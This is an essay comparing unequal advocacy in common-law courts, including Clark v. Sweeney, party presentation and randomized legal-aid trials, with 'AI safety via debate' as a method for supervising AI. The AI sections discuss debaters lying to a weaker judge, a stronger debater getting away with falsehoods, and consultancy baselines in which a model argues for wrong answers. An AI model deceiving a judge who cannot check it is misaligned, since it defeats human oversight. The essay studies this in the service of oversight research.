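# Unequal advocacy in court and in AI debate

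## How courts and AI debates decide from what two sides present

Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries settle disputes by adversarial procedure, in which two opposing parties gather the evidence and choose the arguments, and a judge or jury decides between them. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Both methods are meant to bring out the truth by giving each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This can fail when one side argues much better than the other, because the judge or jury may then hear a stronger case for the wrong answer than for the right one.

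### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

Suppose a joiner builds a counter for a café for $9,000. The café's owner pays $5,000, and the joiner sues for the other $4,000. His lawyer files the signed contract and the unpaid invoice. The owner has no lawyer and spends her time in court describing a crooked shelf. She has an email in which the joiner, embarrassed about the shelf, agreed to accept the $5,000 as full payment, but she forgets to mention it, and the judge orders her to pay the $4,000.

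The ruling is correct on the record, which is everything the judge may use in deciding. The burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a matter, also works against the owner, because a person who says that a creditor forgave a debt normally has to prove it. The judge has no reason to look for an email that nobody has mentioned. Under a rule called party presentation, a court decides a case only on the issues, arguments and evidence that the parties put before it. The US Supreme Court enforced this rule against an appeals court in *Clark v. Sweeney*.

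Courts in continental Europe give the judge more of the work, which English-speaking lawyers call the inquisitorial style. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) compares how inquisitorial and adversarial criminal trials handle witnesses. In the inquisitorial style, the judge starts with a file that summarizes what each witness is likely to know. The judge asks the witness to tell the story freely, then asks questions, and the parties ask theirs only at the end. In the adversarial style, each party calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing them, and the opponent cross-examines them, so the judge hears two one-sided accounts in alternation. An adversarial judge may interrupt, but an appeals court may reverse a judge who does it too much, and a judge without a file has trouble thinking of useful questions.

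A judge in the continental style might well have asked the café owner what she and the joiner said to each other after the job, and so learned of the email. But it is easy to exaggerate the contrast with adversarial courts. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed a set of experiments on the two systems in 1977, objected that European procedure is itself basically adversarial. Lawyers there also oppose each other and suggest most of the evidence, so the larger difference between the systems is who asks the questions.

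### The case for partisan advocates and the case against

The classic defence of the adversarial system comes from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard. He argued that a judge who investigates alone has to form a theory of the case early to know what to look for, and then tends to fit later evidence to it. Two advocates committed to opposite conclusions keep the question open until the judge has heard the best case for each. Fuller also thought that this kind of participation is what makes a proceeding a trial. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) rejects the rival view that a litigant needs only a judge and a chance to appear, and may then stay silent or propose a throw of the dice. That view describes the café owner's day in court fairly well.

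An experiment by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker bears on Fuller's claim about hasty judges. Half of the participants first read a series of cases in which similar conduct mostly turned out to be unlawful. Everyone then received fifty facts about a new case, twenty-five pointing each way. Some heard all fifty from a single presenter, and others heard them from a prosecutor and a defender. Diamond and Zeisel report that the earlier cases swayed verdicts less when two opposed presenters gave the facts. They suggest that people discount what a partisan tells them and are less wary of a neutral source. This is decent evidence for Fuller's claim, but only when the sides are evenly matched, because the experimenters gave each side exactly half of the facts.

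The classic complaint about trials is that the two sides are unequally matched and that advocates are not trying to inform anyone. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, compared the American trial to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, built on Frank's book in a lecture, *The Search for Truth* (Frankel, 1975). He argued that courts leave the investigation to paid partisans and then "wait passively for what the parties will present". Lawyers make honest witnesses look unreliable, stop questioning just before a damaging answer, look for experts who will agree with them and avoid learning inconvenient facts from their own clients. These techniques do expose liars, but Frankel objected that they work just as well against people who are telling the truth, so lawyers' skill with them affects verdicts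 regardless of who deserves to win.

Frankel did not think that judges could fix this through active judging, in which a judge asks questions, explains things or gathers evidence to make up for what a party leaves out. An American judge knows the case only from what the parties have shown, and so may expose one side's secret without ever suspecting the other's. Experienced judges disagreed about active judging, and Frankel reports that Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge he admired, had become more active over the years. Frankel preferred to change the lawyers' duties. His draft rule would require lawyers to report relevant evidence they do not plan to use, including evidence they would have found with reasonable diligence. Under that rule, the joiner's lawyer would have had to ask about correspondence and hand over the email.

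Frankel admitted that his factual claims were "neither quantified nor tightly documented", but some numbers did exist. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a stabbing case where the main question was self-defence. The students bought facts with points, then chose which ones to pass on to the court. The researchers told half of them to win for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision, and they controlled how much of the evidence favoured each side.

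The partisan attorneys gave the court almost nothing that hurt their clients. When two partisans faced each other over evenly split evidence, their omissions cancelled out, so the evidence that reached the court was still about even. When a partisan faced a neutral attorney, an even split became roughly 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour, and a 75 to 25 advantage grew to 88 to 12. No judge ruled on the evidence, so the experiment measures how far one-sided advocacy tilts the evidence but not how far it tilts verdicts.

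Two partisans did not always give the court an accurate picture of the evidence. When the evidence was split 25 to 75 against one side, the court received a split closer to 36 to 64, apparently because students with bad facts kept buying more until they had enough good ones. Lind and colleagues thought this might be a virtue of the system, because it could correct for early evidence that misleads. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that it would happen in practice. Each student had only one case, but an overworked public defender may neglect a weak case to spend time on a client with better chances, so the weaker side may not get the extra effort.

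### AI debate

Developers can train a model by having people rate its answers, but this works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. To address this problem, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) having a second AI system attack the answer. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

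"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew neither fact beforehand and does not have to weigh every consideration about the two places. The debaters follow one line of attack and reply until they reach a point that the judge can assess. If both debaters are good enough, that line was the best attack available, and the judge can infer something from this about all the lines they left out.

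All of this depends on the proposal's stated assumption that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. Their proof concerns an idealized judge, a computer program *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means it can do only quick checks. In a two-step debate on a question *q*, the first debater wins if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, meaning that some statement *x* convinces the judge whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With perfect play and a polynomial number of turns, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time.

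For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do a little arithmetic and check whether that number is prime. The theorem assumes that Bob picks a half with a false count every time. If he picks a half that Alice counted correctly, the debate ends on a number about which she is right, and the judge accepts her false total.

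The 2018 paper also includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels of an image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then used this classifier to judge a debate between two players, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. The players took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the one claiming the true digit won 88.9% of the time. Both players chose pixels with the same search method, so the two sides were again evenly matched. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this matters, because a debater much stronger than its opponent may get away with lies. They expected to avoid this problem through self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides.

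Debate in this form differs from a trial in two ways. No client assigns the debaters a position, so both may argue for the same answer if they think it is right. A debater can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's claims, whereas a lawyer who left the rest unanswered would risk losing. Experiments usually remove the first difference by assigning one debater the wrong answer, which makes them much more like a trial. The debater with the correct answer is called the honest debater, whether or not it argues well.

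The central assumption is also more plausible for some questions than for others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations, where it is easy to see who is right, with choosing between two immigration policies, where a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

Researchers also need a judge who is weaker than the debaters, and they commonly get one by hiding information from the judge or by using a less capable model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds drawbacks in both methods. Hiding information doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, so it doesn't reproduce the position of a person facing a system that reasons better. A less capable model may be too poor at following arguments for its verdicts to mean much. The review also found that when no information was hidden, debate had not significantly outperformed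 asking the weak judge directly.

To see whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) use a baseline called consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. The expert gets twice the space per turn so that the judge reads as much as in a debate. They chose this setup as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, which can teach a model to sound right to people who cannot check its answers. Consultancy resembles a court hearing that only one party attends, although the judge knows that the speaker is as likely to be wrong as right.

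### Three ways for a side to be weak

The café owner had no advocate. Similarly, when a consultant argues for the wrong answer, nobody argues for the correct one or points out the facts that support it.

She could also have lost because her lawyer read the email but did not see that it ended the debt. Similarly, a model in a debate might have the whole source text but quote the wrong line. These are examples of a skill gap, a difference in the two advocates' persuasive ability that is separate from the merits of their sides.

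Or she could have lacked access to the evidence. If the joiner had made his promise in a phone call and held the only recording, even the best lawyer would have needed a way to make him produce it. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case for debate, in which a coin stays hidden and nobody can usefully argue about whether it landed heads.

These weaknesses call for different remedies. A judge who asks "did you two write to each other afterwards?" can help an owner who has the email, with or without a bad lawyer, but can do much less for one who never had it. Studies tend to vary one kind of weakness at a time. In the experiment by Lind and colleagues, both attorneys drew on the same pool of facts, so the 10-point tilt came from partisanship, not unequal access. Outside the laboratory, the weaknesses occur together, since a person who cannot pay for a good lawyer usually cannot pay for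 an investigator either.

### Changed outcomes and correct answers

Research on courts and research on AI debate measure different things. Damaska notes that measuring the accuracy of verdicts requires independent knowledge of what happened, which researchers seldom have. They can instead compare outcomes. If they give lawyers to a randomly chosen half of a group of litigants and that half wins more often, the lawyers changed some results. But the win rate doesn't show whether the extra wins went to people like the café owner or to people who owed the money and had someone good at arguing that they did not.

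Debate experiments avoid this by using questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues took theirs from a reading test on science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. This let them measure how often the judges were right, which no court study can do. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of unequal advocacy, however. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right when the debaters are matched. The same questions are then debated again, with the stronger debater on the correct side in 50 debates and on the wrong side in the other 50. If the judge gets 45 right in the first group and 35 in the second, the total is still 80, even though the difference in skill has changed at least ten verdicts. To show the effect, an experimenter has to report accuracy separately for the two groups. That requires an answer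 key, which someone using debate on a question that nobody has been able to answer doesn't have. Like the judge in the café case, they have a transcript and no way to look up what is missing from it.

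## Clark v. Sweeney and the American rule of party presentation

The judge in the café case did not know the email existed. *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) concerns a harder situation, in which judges notice something a party's lawyers left out. Two federal appeals judges read the record of a murder trial, found failures on which the prisoner had not based a claim, and ordered a new trial because of them. The Supreme Court reversed with no recorded dissent.

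### A juror visits the crime scene

One night in April 2010, Jeremiah Sweeney was arguing with neighbours in Prince George's County, Maryland, about stolen marijuana. According to prosecution witnesses, he opened fire, missed the people he was aiming at and killed a bystander about 75 yards away. At his 2011 trial, the prosecution called sixteen witnesses, and Sweeney's lawyer, Justin Nunzio, called none. Nobody had found the murder weapon, so the case rested on eyewitnesses. Nunzio tried to show through cross-examination that the angle of the wound pointed to another man as the shooter.

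The judge had told the jurors not to investigate on their own, but Juror 4 visited the scene on the evening before deliberations. Thirty-five minutes into deliberations, the judge received a note about the visit. The appeals court's opinions, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2025) to Maryland's Supreme Court petition, quote the trial transcript on what followed. The judge called Juror 4 over, asked what had happened and began to ask whether it would affect him. "No, sir. Not at all," the juror answered. Nunzio asked whether the other jurors knew. Juror 4 said they did, that they had stopped him from saying more, and that they would have no problem deciding on the evidence.

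Nobody questioned the other jurors. Nunzio and the prosecutor both liked the idea of taking the whole jury to the scene, but the sheriff could not arrange it that day. While the judge looked into the visit, the jurors waited together for more than an hour, apparently with Juror 4 among them. The judge then dismissed Juror 4, Sweeney agreed to continue with eleven jurors, and they convicted him after about an hour and a quarter. The judge sentenced him to two consecutive life terms plus thirty years.

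### One claim and a different ruling

Sweeney argued in Maryland's courts that Nunzio had been ineffective, meaning so deficient that he had violated Sweeney's constitutional right to counsel. He said a competent lawyer would have asked the judge to question all the jurors before agreeing to go on. Nunzio testified that he had offered Sweeney a mistrial, which would have meant starting again with a new jury. They decided against it because the cross-examinations had gone well and might not work a second time. The state court rejected Sweeney's claim. He then petitioned a federal court for habeas corpus, asking it to rule that his imprisonment was unlawful, and lost again.

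Sweeney could have made a different claim from the same facts, that the trial judge denied him an impartial jury by not finding out what the jurors had heard. Under federal law, a federal court normally may not consider such a claim unless it was first brought in the state courts, and the federal trial court noted that Sweeney had never brought it there.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, ruled two to one in his favour. Judge Gregory wrote that the problems went well beyond Nunzio. Juror 4 had disobeyed instructions, and the trial judge had asked him too little, sent him back to wait with the others and never told them to disregard what he had said. Gregory compared the trial to a game of Jenga, in which the tower survives the loss of one or two pieces but not of several. He admitted that Sweeney had "not cleanly articulated" the issue, but thought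 special circumstances justified deciding it. He also held that the errors were so basic that Sweeney did not have to show they had affected the verdict.

In a dissent of about fifty pages, Judge Quattlebaum called this argument "the majority's and the majority's alone". That is slightly overstated, because Sweeney did argue in his federal petition that the trial court, as well as Nunzio, had a duty to find out how far the visit had tainted the jury, and he listed three things the trial judge had failed to do. But his lawyers presented these failures as part of a complaint about Nunzio, and Maryland had answered that complaint.

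The Supreme Court received Maryland's petition in July 2025, asked Sweeney's lawyers for a response and decided the case in November without full briefing or oral argument. In an unsigned four-page opinion, the justices wrote that the Fourth Circuit had replaced Sweeney's simple claim with one he never made and Maryland had no chance to answer. They compared judges to baseball umpires, who call balls and strikes but do not bat.

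The justices sent the case back for a ruling on whether Nunzio had been ineffective. Gregory had already found Nunzio's work deficient, but Quattlebaum objected that Gregory had spent barely two paragraphs on whether better work would probably have changed the result. A state court has already rejected the claim, so the Supreme Court reminded the Fourth Circuit that it may grant relief only if every fair-minded jurist would agree that every reasonable lawyer would have decided differently.

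Even when a prisoner claims that his lawyer argued badly, judges may consider only the claim he makes. He usually needs another lawyer to present that claim well, and that lawyer can also leave things out. Under the federal habeas statute, the habeas lawyer's incompetence is not itself a ground for relief.

### From Greenlaw to Margolin

In the Supreme Court's *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), the same rule protected a defendant. Michael Greenlaw belonged to a Minneapolis gang that sold crack cocaine, and a jury convicted him of seven offences, including two for carrying a gun during a crime. The second gun conviction required at least 25 years, but the trial judge misread the law and gave him 10, which made his total 442 months. Greenlaw appealed and argued for a total of 15 years. The government did not appeal, and mentioned the judge's mistake only to rebut his argument that the sentence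 was too long. The Eighth Circuit rejected all of Greenlaw's arguments and ordered the trial judge to add the missing 15 years, though no one had asked it to.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that an appeals court may not change a judgment to benefit a party that has not appealed. Congress had let senior Justice Department officials decide whether to seek a longer sentence, and judges should not decide for them. She also thought defendants need fair warning, since otherwise a prisoner who appeals risks a longer sentence that nobody requested. Her ruling left in place a sentence that was plainly shorter than the law required.

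The Ninth Circuit went further in the case that led to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in San Jose. She charged clients up to $6,800 each for applications to a programme whose deadline she knew they had missed, and collected more than $3.3 million. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging noncitizens to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, she argued that the law did not cover what she had done, and that if it did, it violated her own rights to speak and to petition the government.

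The appeals judges had already heard argument when they invited three organizations to address questions the judges had raised themselves. One was whether the law was overbroad, meaning that it prohibited so much protected speech that a court should strike it down even if Sineneng-Smith's own speech was not protected. The judges gave the organizations 20 minutes for argument and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer 10. Her lawyer adopted the new theory without elaboration, and the judges struck down the law. Ginsburg, now writing for a unanimous Court, asked how the lawyer could have done otherwise. She described party presentation as "supple, not ironclad", but thought that the Ninth Circuit had taken over the appeal. The Court sent the case back to be decided in a form closer to the one the parties had argued.

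Six months after *Clark*, the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit again in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026). An association of immigration judges had challenged a policy requiring the judges to get approval before giving work-related speeches. A 1978 statute sends most workplace complaints by federal employees to an administrative board instead of a trial court. The association accepted this but argued that its own complaint fell outside the statute. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, but it questioned whether the statute still kept any such complaints out of court, because the president had removed officials who ran the system and the board lacked enough members to act. It sent the case back for fact-finding on that question without hearing from either side on it.

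In *Bonus 230*, Vladeck calls the *Margolin* ruling narrow and almost technical on its face. The ruling still mattered to the association, which had nothing else left to rely on. The Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Federal Policy Silencing Immigration Judges* (2026) reports that the justices refused the same day to hear the association's own petition, on whether federal employees may challenge such speech restrictions directly in court.

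### When judges may act without a request

Jurisdiction, a court's legal power to hear a case, is the oldest exception. Judges must check it even if neither side objects, because the parties cannot agree to give a court power that the Constitution or Congress has withheld. Ginsburg attached to her *Sineneng-Smith* opinion a list of recent cases in which the Supreme Court itself had ordered extra briefs. Several concerned standing, which requires a plaintiff to have a real injury that a court can remedy. *Margolin* also concerned jurisdiction, but there the Fourth Circuit was looking for a way to keep a case in court, despite a concession by the party that wanted to be there. The justices did not discuss whether the exception could ever apply when a court is trying to keep a case.

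A federal appeals court may also correct a plain error, an obvious mistake that affects a defendant's substantial rights, even if the defence lawyer missed it at trial. The rule is meant to keep people from staying in prison because their lawyer failed to object to such a mistake. The Eighth Circuit relied on it to lengthen Greenlaw's sentence. The Supreme Court answered that it had never used plain error to improve a judgment for a party that had not sought review.

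Courts read filings generously when the filer has no lawyer, because a layperson may have a good claim without knowing its legal name. In *Castro v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court confirmed that judges may relabel a prisoner's motion to avoid dismissing it needlessly, but they must first warn the prisoner if the new label would restrict later motions. In *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007), a prisoner without a lawyer wrote that officials had stopped his treatment for hepatitis C. The lower courts found his complaint too vague, but the justices revived it, partly because judges should not hold a complaint written without a lawyer to the standard they apply to lawyers.

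Ginsburg's opinions suggest how much the general rule depends on good lawyers. In *Greenlaw* she quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's line that the system assumes "the parties know what is best for them". When she quoted it again in *Sineneng-Smith*, she replaced "the parties" with "parties represented by competent counsel". Sweeney had an appointed lawyer for his federal petition, so he could not expect the generous reading that courts give a prisoner writing alone. The Court was not asked to decide whether that lawyer had chosen the right claim.

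Judges also appoint outside lawyers when a party gives up a position. An outsider who offers arguments to a court is called a friend of the court, or *amicus curiae*. By the time Greenlaw's case reached the Supreme Court, the government agreed with him that the Eighth Circuit was wrong, so nobody was left to defend the longer sentence. The justices invited the lawyer Jay Jorgensen to defend it so they would still hear both sides. Unlike the organizations in *Sineneng-Smith*, Jorgensen addressed a question already in the case.

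The law professors Devins and Prakash object to all such invitations and question whether federal courts have any power to ask outsiders for legal advice. One of their examples is a 2012 order in which the Fifth Circuit directed the Justice Department to explain whether the Obama administration accepted that courts may strike down laws.

### Should judges hold back?

A judge who raises a new argument usually helps one side. Miller (2023) asks whether a court that starts making arguments for the parties will do so equally for both. This would be hard to check because nobody records the arguments that judges notice but don't mention.

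A judge may also mistake a choice for an oversight. The government had decided not to seek a longer sentence for Greenlaw. Nunzio may have been wrong to give up a mistrial, but he had a reason. That reason is not in the trial transcript, and it came out only because the state court held a hearing on the claim that Sweeney did make. In *Greenlaw*, the Supreme Court quoted appeals judge Richard Arnold, who wrote that lawyers almost always know far more about their cases than judges do.

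The Fourth Circuit's opinions in *Clark* are good evidence for Arnold's point. Juror 4 had said he could decide on the trial evidence, and Gregory inferred that the visit had confirmed the prosecution's case. Quattlebaum observed that the juror did not say that. Gregory also faulted the trial judge for not separating the jurors, based on a seemingly sarcastic remark about putting them in twelve different rooms.

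But Quattlebaum may himself have misread the *Appendix*. The note to the judge said that Juror 4 had been to the scene, that some witnesses were there and that "there was no interaction". Quattlebaum took this to mean that the jurors had not discussed what Juror 4 saw. The more natural reading is that Juror 4 had not spoken to the witnesses. A few questions at trial would have settled the matter, but the appeals judges were reading the transcript more than a decade later and could not ask them.

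Critics of the rule reply that these risks must be weighed against the harm that bad lawyers do. In *Party presentation*, a commentary from December 2025, the law professor Rory Little points out that trial judges see unequal lawyers and unequal resources every day. If a lawyer misses an important issue, the client may suffer a serious injustice that the judge could have prevented. Little adds that the justices in *Clark* cited no statute or constitutional provision for the rule, and that courts have long claimed the power to correct a miscarriage of justice.

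Little's worry that *Clark* could create a rule without exceptions seems overstated. The justices held that the Fourth Circuit had abused its discretion, which implies that it had some discretion. The plain error rule, which Little suggests would fit the Fourth Circuit's view of the trial, doesn't help Sweeney much either. It applies to federal prosecutions, and Sweeney was attacking a state conviction through habeas corpus, where Congress has deliberately limited what federal judges may do. Little's point about unequal lawyers is stronger, and the justices did not answer it in *Clark*.

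Frost (2009), in *The Limits of Advocacy*, defends judges for a different reason. Courts make law for everyone who comes later, so if the parties overlook the right legal argument, people outside the case may have to live with a bad precedent. Frost notes that the Supreme Court decided some of its most famous cases on grounds that no party had raised, including *Mapp v. Ohio*, which barred illegally seized evidence from state criminal trials.

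This is a good argument for raising neglected questions of law, but it gives less support to the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Clark*. That opinion was unpublished, so it did not bind later courts, and much of the disagreement was about what had happened in one jury room. Frost's argument is also a better reason to protect the public than to protect a badly represented client, since a judge who cares only about precedent has no reason to mention the café owner's email.

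The justices do not always follow the rule. Morrison & Foerster's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* compares *Clark* with *Trump v. Illinois*, decided a month later, in which the president wanted to deploy the National Guard in Chicago. The statute applied if he could not enforce the law with the "regular forces". Neither side had disputed what that phrase meant, but the Court ordered briefs on it and then ruled against the president on that basis. Justice Samuel Alito cited *Clark* in dissent, though in *Greenlaw* he had argued for leaving such decisions to the discretion of appeals courts. He stayed silent in *Clark*, Little suspects, because the ruling went against a criminal defendant. That is speculation about motive, but supporters of the rule raise the same concern about neutrality in lower courts.

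### What a chance to reply adds

Little and Frost both accept that the parties should get to respond when a judge raises something new. Little thinks the Fourth Circuit should have asked Maryland about the wider failures before ordering a new trial. Maryland could then have argued that Sweeney had not gone through the state courts first, and cited an earlier Fourth Circuit decision, *Sherman v. Smith*, which treated a juror's visit to a crime scene as an error that may be harmless. Quattlebaum relied on that decision in his dissent. Gregory distinguished it because only the juror had been at fault there. A reply from Maryland would have let him test that distinction before he ruled.

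The party that the judge wants to help may also have a view on whether it should get that help. In *Greenlaw*, the government told the Supreme Court that the Eighth Circuit should not have increased the defendant's sentence by fifteen years. The Eighth Circuit might have learned the government's position beforehand if it had asked.

A reply does less to keep the judge neutral, because the judge has still chosen which question to ask. The government and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer were both allowed to answer the invited organizations, and the Supreme Court reversed anyway. A reply also does little if the party replying has a bad lawyer or none. Suppose the judge in the café case wrongly suspects that the joiner used cheaper wood than he promised. A competent lawyer could produce the receipts, but a joiner without a lawyer might not realize he needs them.

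The same problem would arise in AI debate if a judge based the decision on a theory that neither debater had mentioned, because nobody would have challenged it. Another round would let the debaters challenge it, but that would protect the verdict only if the debater who would lose under the theory could explain what was wrong with it.

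## Eviction and unemployment cases where lawyers were offered at random

Little's complaint about unequal lawyers doesn't establish how often a better lawyer would change the result. The café owner plainly needed one, but some people without lawyers would lose even with a lawyer, and others win on their own. To measure how often a lawyer changes the result, researchers have offered free lawyers to people chosen at random. The offers made a large difference in two American eviction experiments, but had no clear effect in a third eviction experiment or in one on unemployment benefits.

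### Why comparing win rates misleads

Suppose tenants in a court keep their homes 60% of the time with lawyers and only 30% of the time without them. The lawyers may have doubled their clients' chances, or a legal aid office with room for one applicant in five may have picked the cases it expected to win. Those tenants would have done better than average even without lawyers. If the office picked the most desperate cases instead, the comparison understates how much its lawyers helped.

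Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, found selection effects throughout the dozens of studies they reviewed. Clients cause some of these distortions, because people who look for a lawyer may be more determined or have more at stake. Judges may cause others by appointing lawyers with the likely result in mind. Many studies also fail to specify how early in a case a person must have a lawyer to count as represented. Greiner and Pattanayak concluded that only two earlier American studies were credible, both of them randomized. They called the rest untrustworthy but stressed that this did not mean the findings were wrong.

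A legal aid office that has to turn people away can use a lottery to decide which of the people it considers eligible are offered a lawyer. Apart from chance differences, the people who get an offer and those who don't will then have equally strong cases and be equally determined.

But the office controls only its own offers. Some people never take up the offer, and some who get no offer find a lawyer elsewhere. Comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not keeps the benefit of the lottery, but it measures the effect of an offer, which is usually smaller than the effect of having a lawyer. Researchers can estimate the second effect by division:

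effect of having a lawyer = difference in results ÷ difference in the share of people with lawyers

If offers raise the share of people with lawyers by 50 percentage points and the win rate by 10 points, having a lawyer raises the win rate by 20 points among the people who have one because of the offer. This assumes that an offer changes results only by getting people lawyers.

### Two eviction experiments in which lawyers helped

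By one estimate, 98% of landlords and 12% of tenants in New York City's Housing Court had lawyers in the early 1990s. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) evaluated a programme that recruited volunteer lawyers for tenants in Manhattan. A paralegal approached people waiting in line to answer a claim for unpaid rent and looked for those poor enough to qualify for legal aid. A legal aid lawyer then met each tenant to confirm that the tenant faced eviction and would benefit from a lawyer. After confirming this, the lawyer received a numbered envelope with an instruction to go ahead or not. If the instruction was not to go ahead, the tenant went back to their place in line.

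The experiment covered 268 tenants, half of whom were offered a lawyer. Courts entered judgments against 32% of these tenants and 52% of the others. Tenants offered a lawyer were also less likely to miss court (16% against 28%). Their cases took longer (111 days against 82), but fewer led to motions after the judgment to delay an eviction, undo a settlement or return to an apartment (13% against 29%).

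Only 56% of the tenants with an offer ended up with a lawyer, mainly because the staff had at first marked some cases for advice or a paralegal's help. Of the tenants without an offer, 4% found a lawyer on their own. Dividing the 20-point difference in judgments by the 52-point difference in representation gives an effect of about 38 points for having a lawyer. That may be somewhat too high if tenants without a lawyer still benefited from advice. The article's abstract gives judgment rates of 22% for tenants with lawyers and 51% for tenants without them, a gap of 29 points. These figures don't follow from the division and may just compare tenants who had lawyers with those who didn't, which would bring selection effects back in. It is safer to compare the judgment rates of tenants with an offer (32%) and without one (52%).

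Most of the volunteers came from corporate firms, knew little housing law and handled one or two cases each, with close help from legal aid staff. The staff told Seron and colleagues that the lawyers worked out how much rent a tenant actually owed, negotiated time to pay, pursued welfare payments and got rent reductions for missing repairs. Some of this work gave the court facts it would otherwise have lacked. For example, a tenant whose apartment has no heat may owe less than the landlord claims, but under party presentation one of the parties has to raise the problem.

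Seron and colleagues describe the benefits as independent of the merits of the case. This means that the two groups had equally good cases on average. It doesn't show that the extra wins were deserved.

Greiner and Pattanayak ran the second experiment with the statistician Jonathan Hennessy in a Massachusetts District Court, which hears many kinds of cases. It was part of a Boston Bar Association project on whether people facing eviction should have a right to a lawyer. A legal aid office wrote to people soon after their landlords or other owners had sued them, and kept only the cases where it thought full representation could turn a loss into a win. Everyone attended a clinic where lawyers helped them fill out their answer to the lawsuit and their requests for evidence. A lottery then selected 76 of them to be offered a lawyer for the whole case, and the other 53 received no offer.

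*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports that 34% of the people offered a lawyer lost their homes, compared with 62% of the others. Those with an offer also saved an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for those without one. The rent figures are less reliable than the eviction figures, because the standard deviation in the group with an offer was 20 months, which suggests that a few very large savings pulled up the average. The difference in evictions is striking because the group without an offer had already had a lawyer's help with the most important forms.

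### Two experiments without a clear effect

Greiner and colleagues ran their other eviction experiment north of Boston, where most of the cases went to a specialized Housing Court. They compared 85 people who were offered full representation with 99 whom the legal aid office referred to its lawyer-for-the-day programme. A lawyer in that programme typically talked to a client in the hallway for 10 to 25 minutes on the day of a hearing. The lawyer then helped negotiate a settlement, but did not file motions or speak for the client before the judge. People offered full representation got about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average, and the others got at most 1.7 hours.

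The extra hours had no visible effect on who kept their homes. Landlords and other owners got the property back in 67% of the cases with a full offer and 66% of the others. The average saving was 1.8 months' rent with a full offer and 1.6 months without. Among people who had to leave, those with a full offer had 113 days to move out and the others had 82, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

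Court employees called Housing Specialists were officially mediators in this court, but they also investigated facts, answered legal questions, suggested settlement terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Almost all disputes that reached the judge had gone through them first, and the judge also pressed the parties to settle. Of the 137 cases in the experiment that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence.

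The unemployment experiment involved the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent people for free under the supervision of licensed lawyers. In Massachusetts, a worker or employer who loses a first ruling on unemployment benefits can appeal to an administrative law judge. The appeal is a small trial, usually about whether the worker quit or was fired and why. J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*, a summary from a research network known for randomized trials, reports that the Bureau offered representation to 78 of 207 workers who had called for help and gave the other 129 the names and phone numbers of other legal aid providers.

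An offer of help had no statistically significant effect on the chance of winning, but it slowed the case down. Workers with an offer waited 53 days from the first interview to the final decision, while the others waited 37, probably because the students needed time to investigate and prepare. Greiner and Pattanayak point out that this delay could harm clients. The state had wrongly denied benefits at the first stage to about a third of the Bureau's clients, who were going to win on appeal. For them, an offer probably meant going without the money for another two weeks.

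### Possible reasons for the different results

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Experiment | How people got in | Help without the offer | What the court did | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Housing Court | Staff recruited them in line and checked that a lawyer would help | Almost none | Used judges known for helping people without lawyers | Judgments against tenants fell from 52% to 32% |
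| Massachusetts District Court | The legal aid office wrote to them, then chose cases it could turn around | A clinic and help with forms | Had the parties negotiate in the hallway | Loss of the home fell from 62% to 34% |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | They called for help, and the office screened lightly | A clinic, help with forms and a lawyer for the day | Had staff investigate and press for settlements | No clear change (66% and 67% lost the home) |
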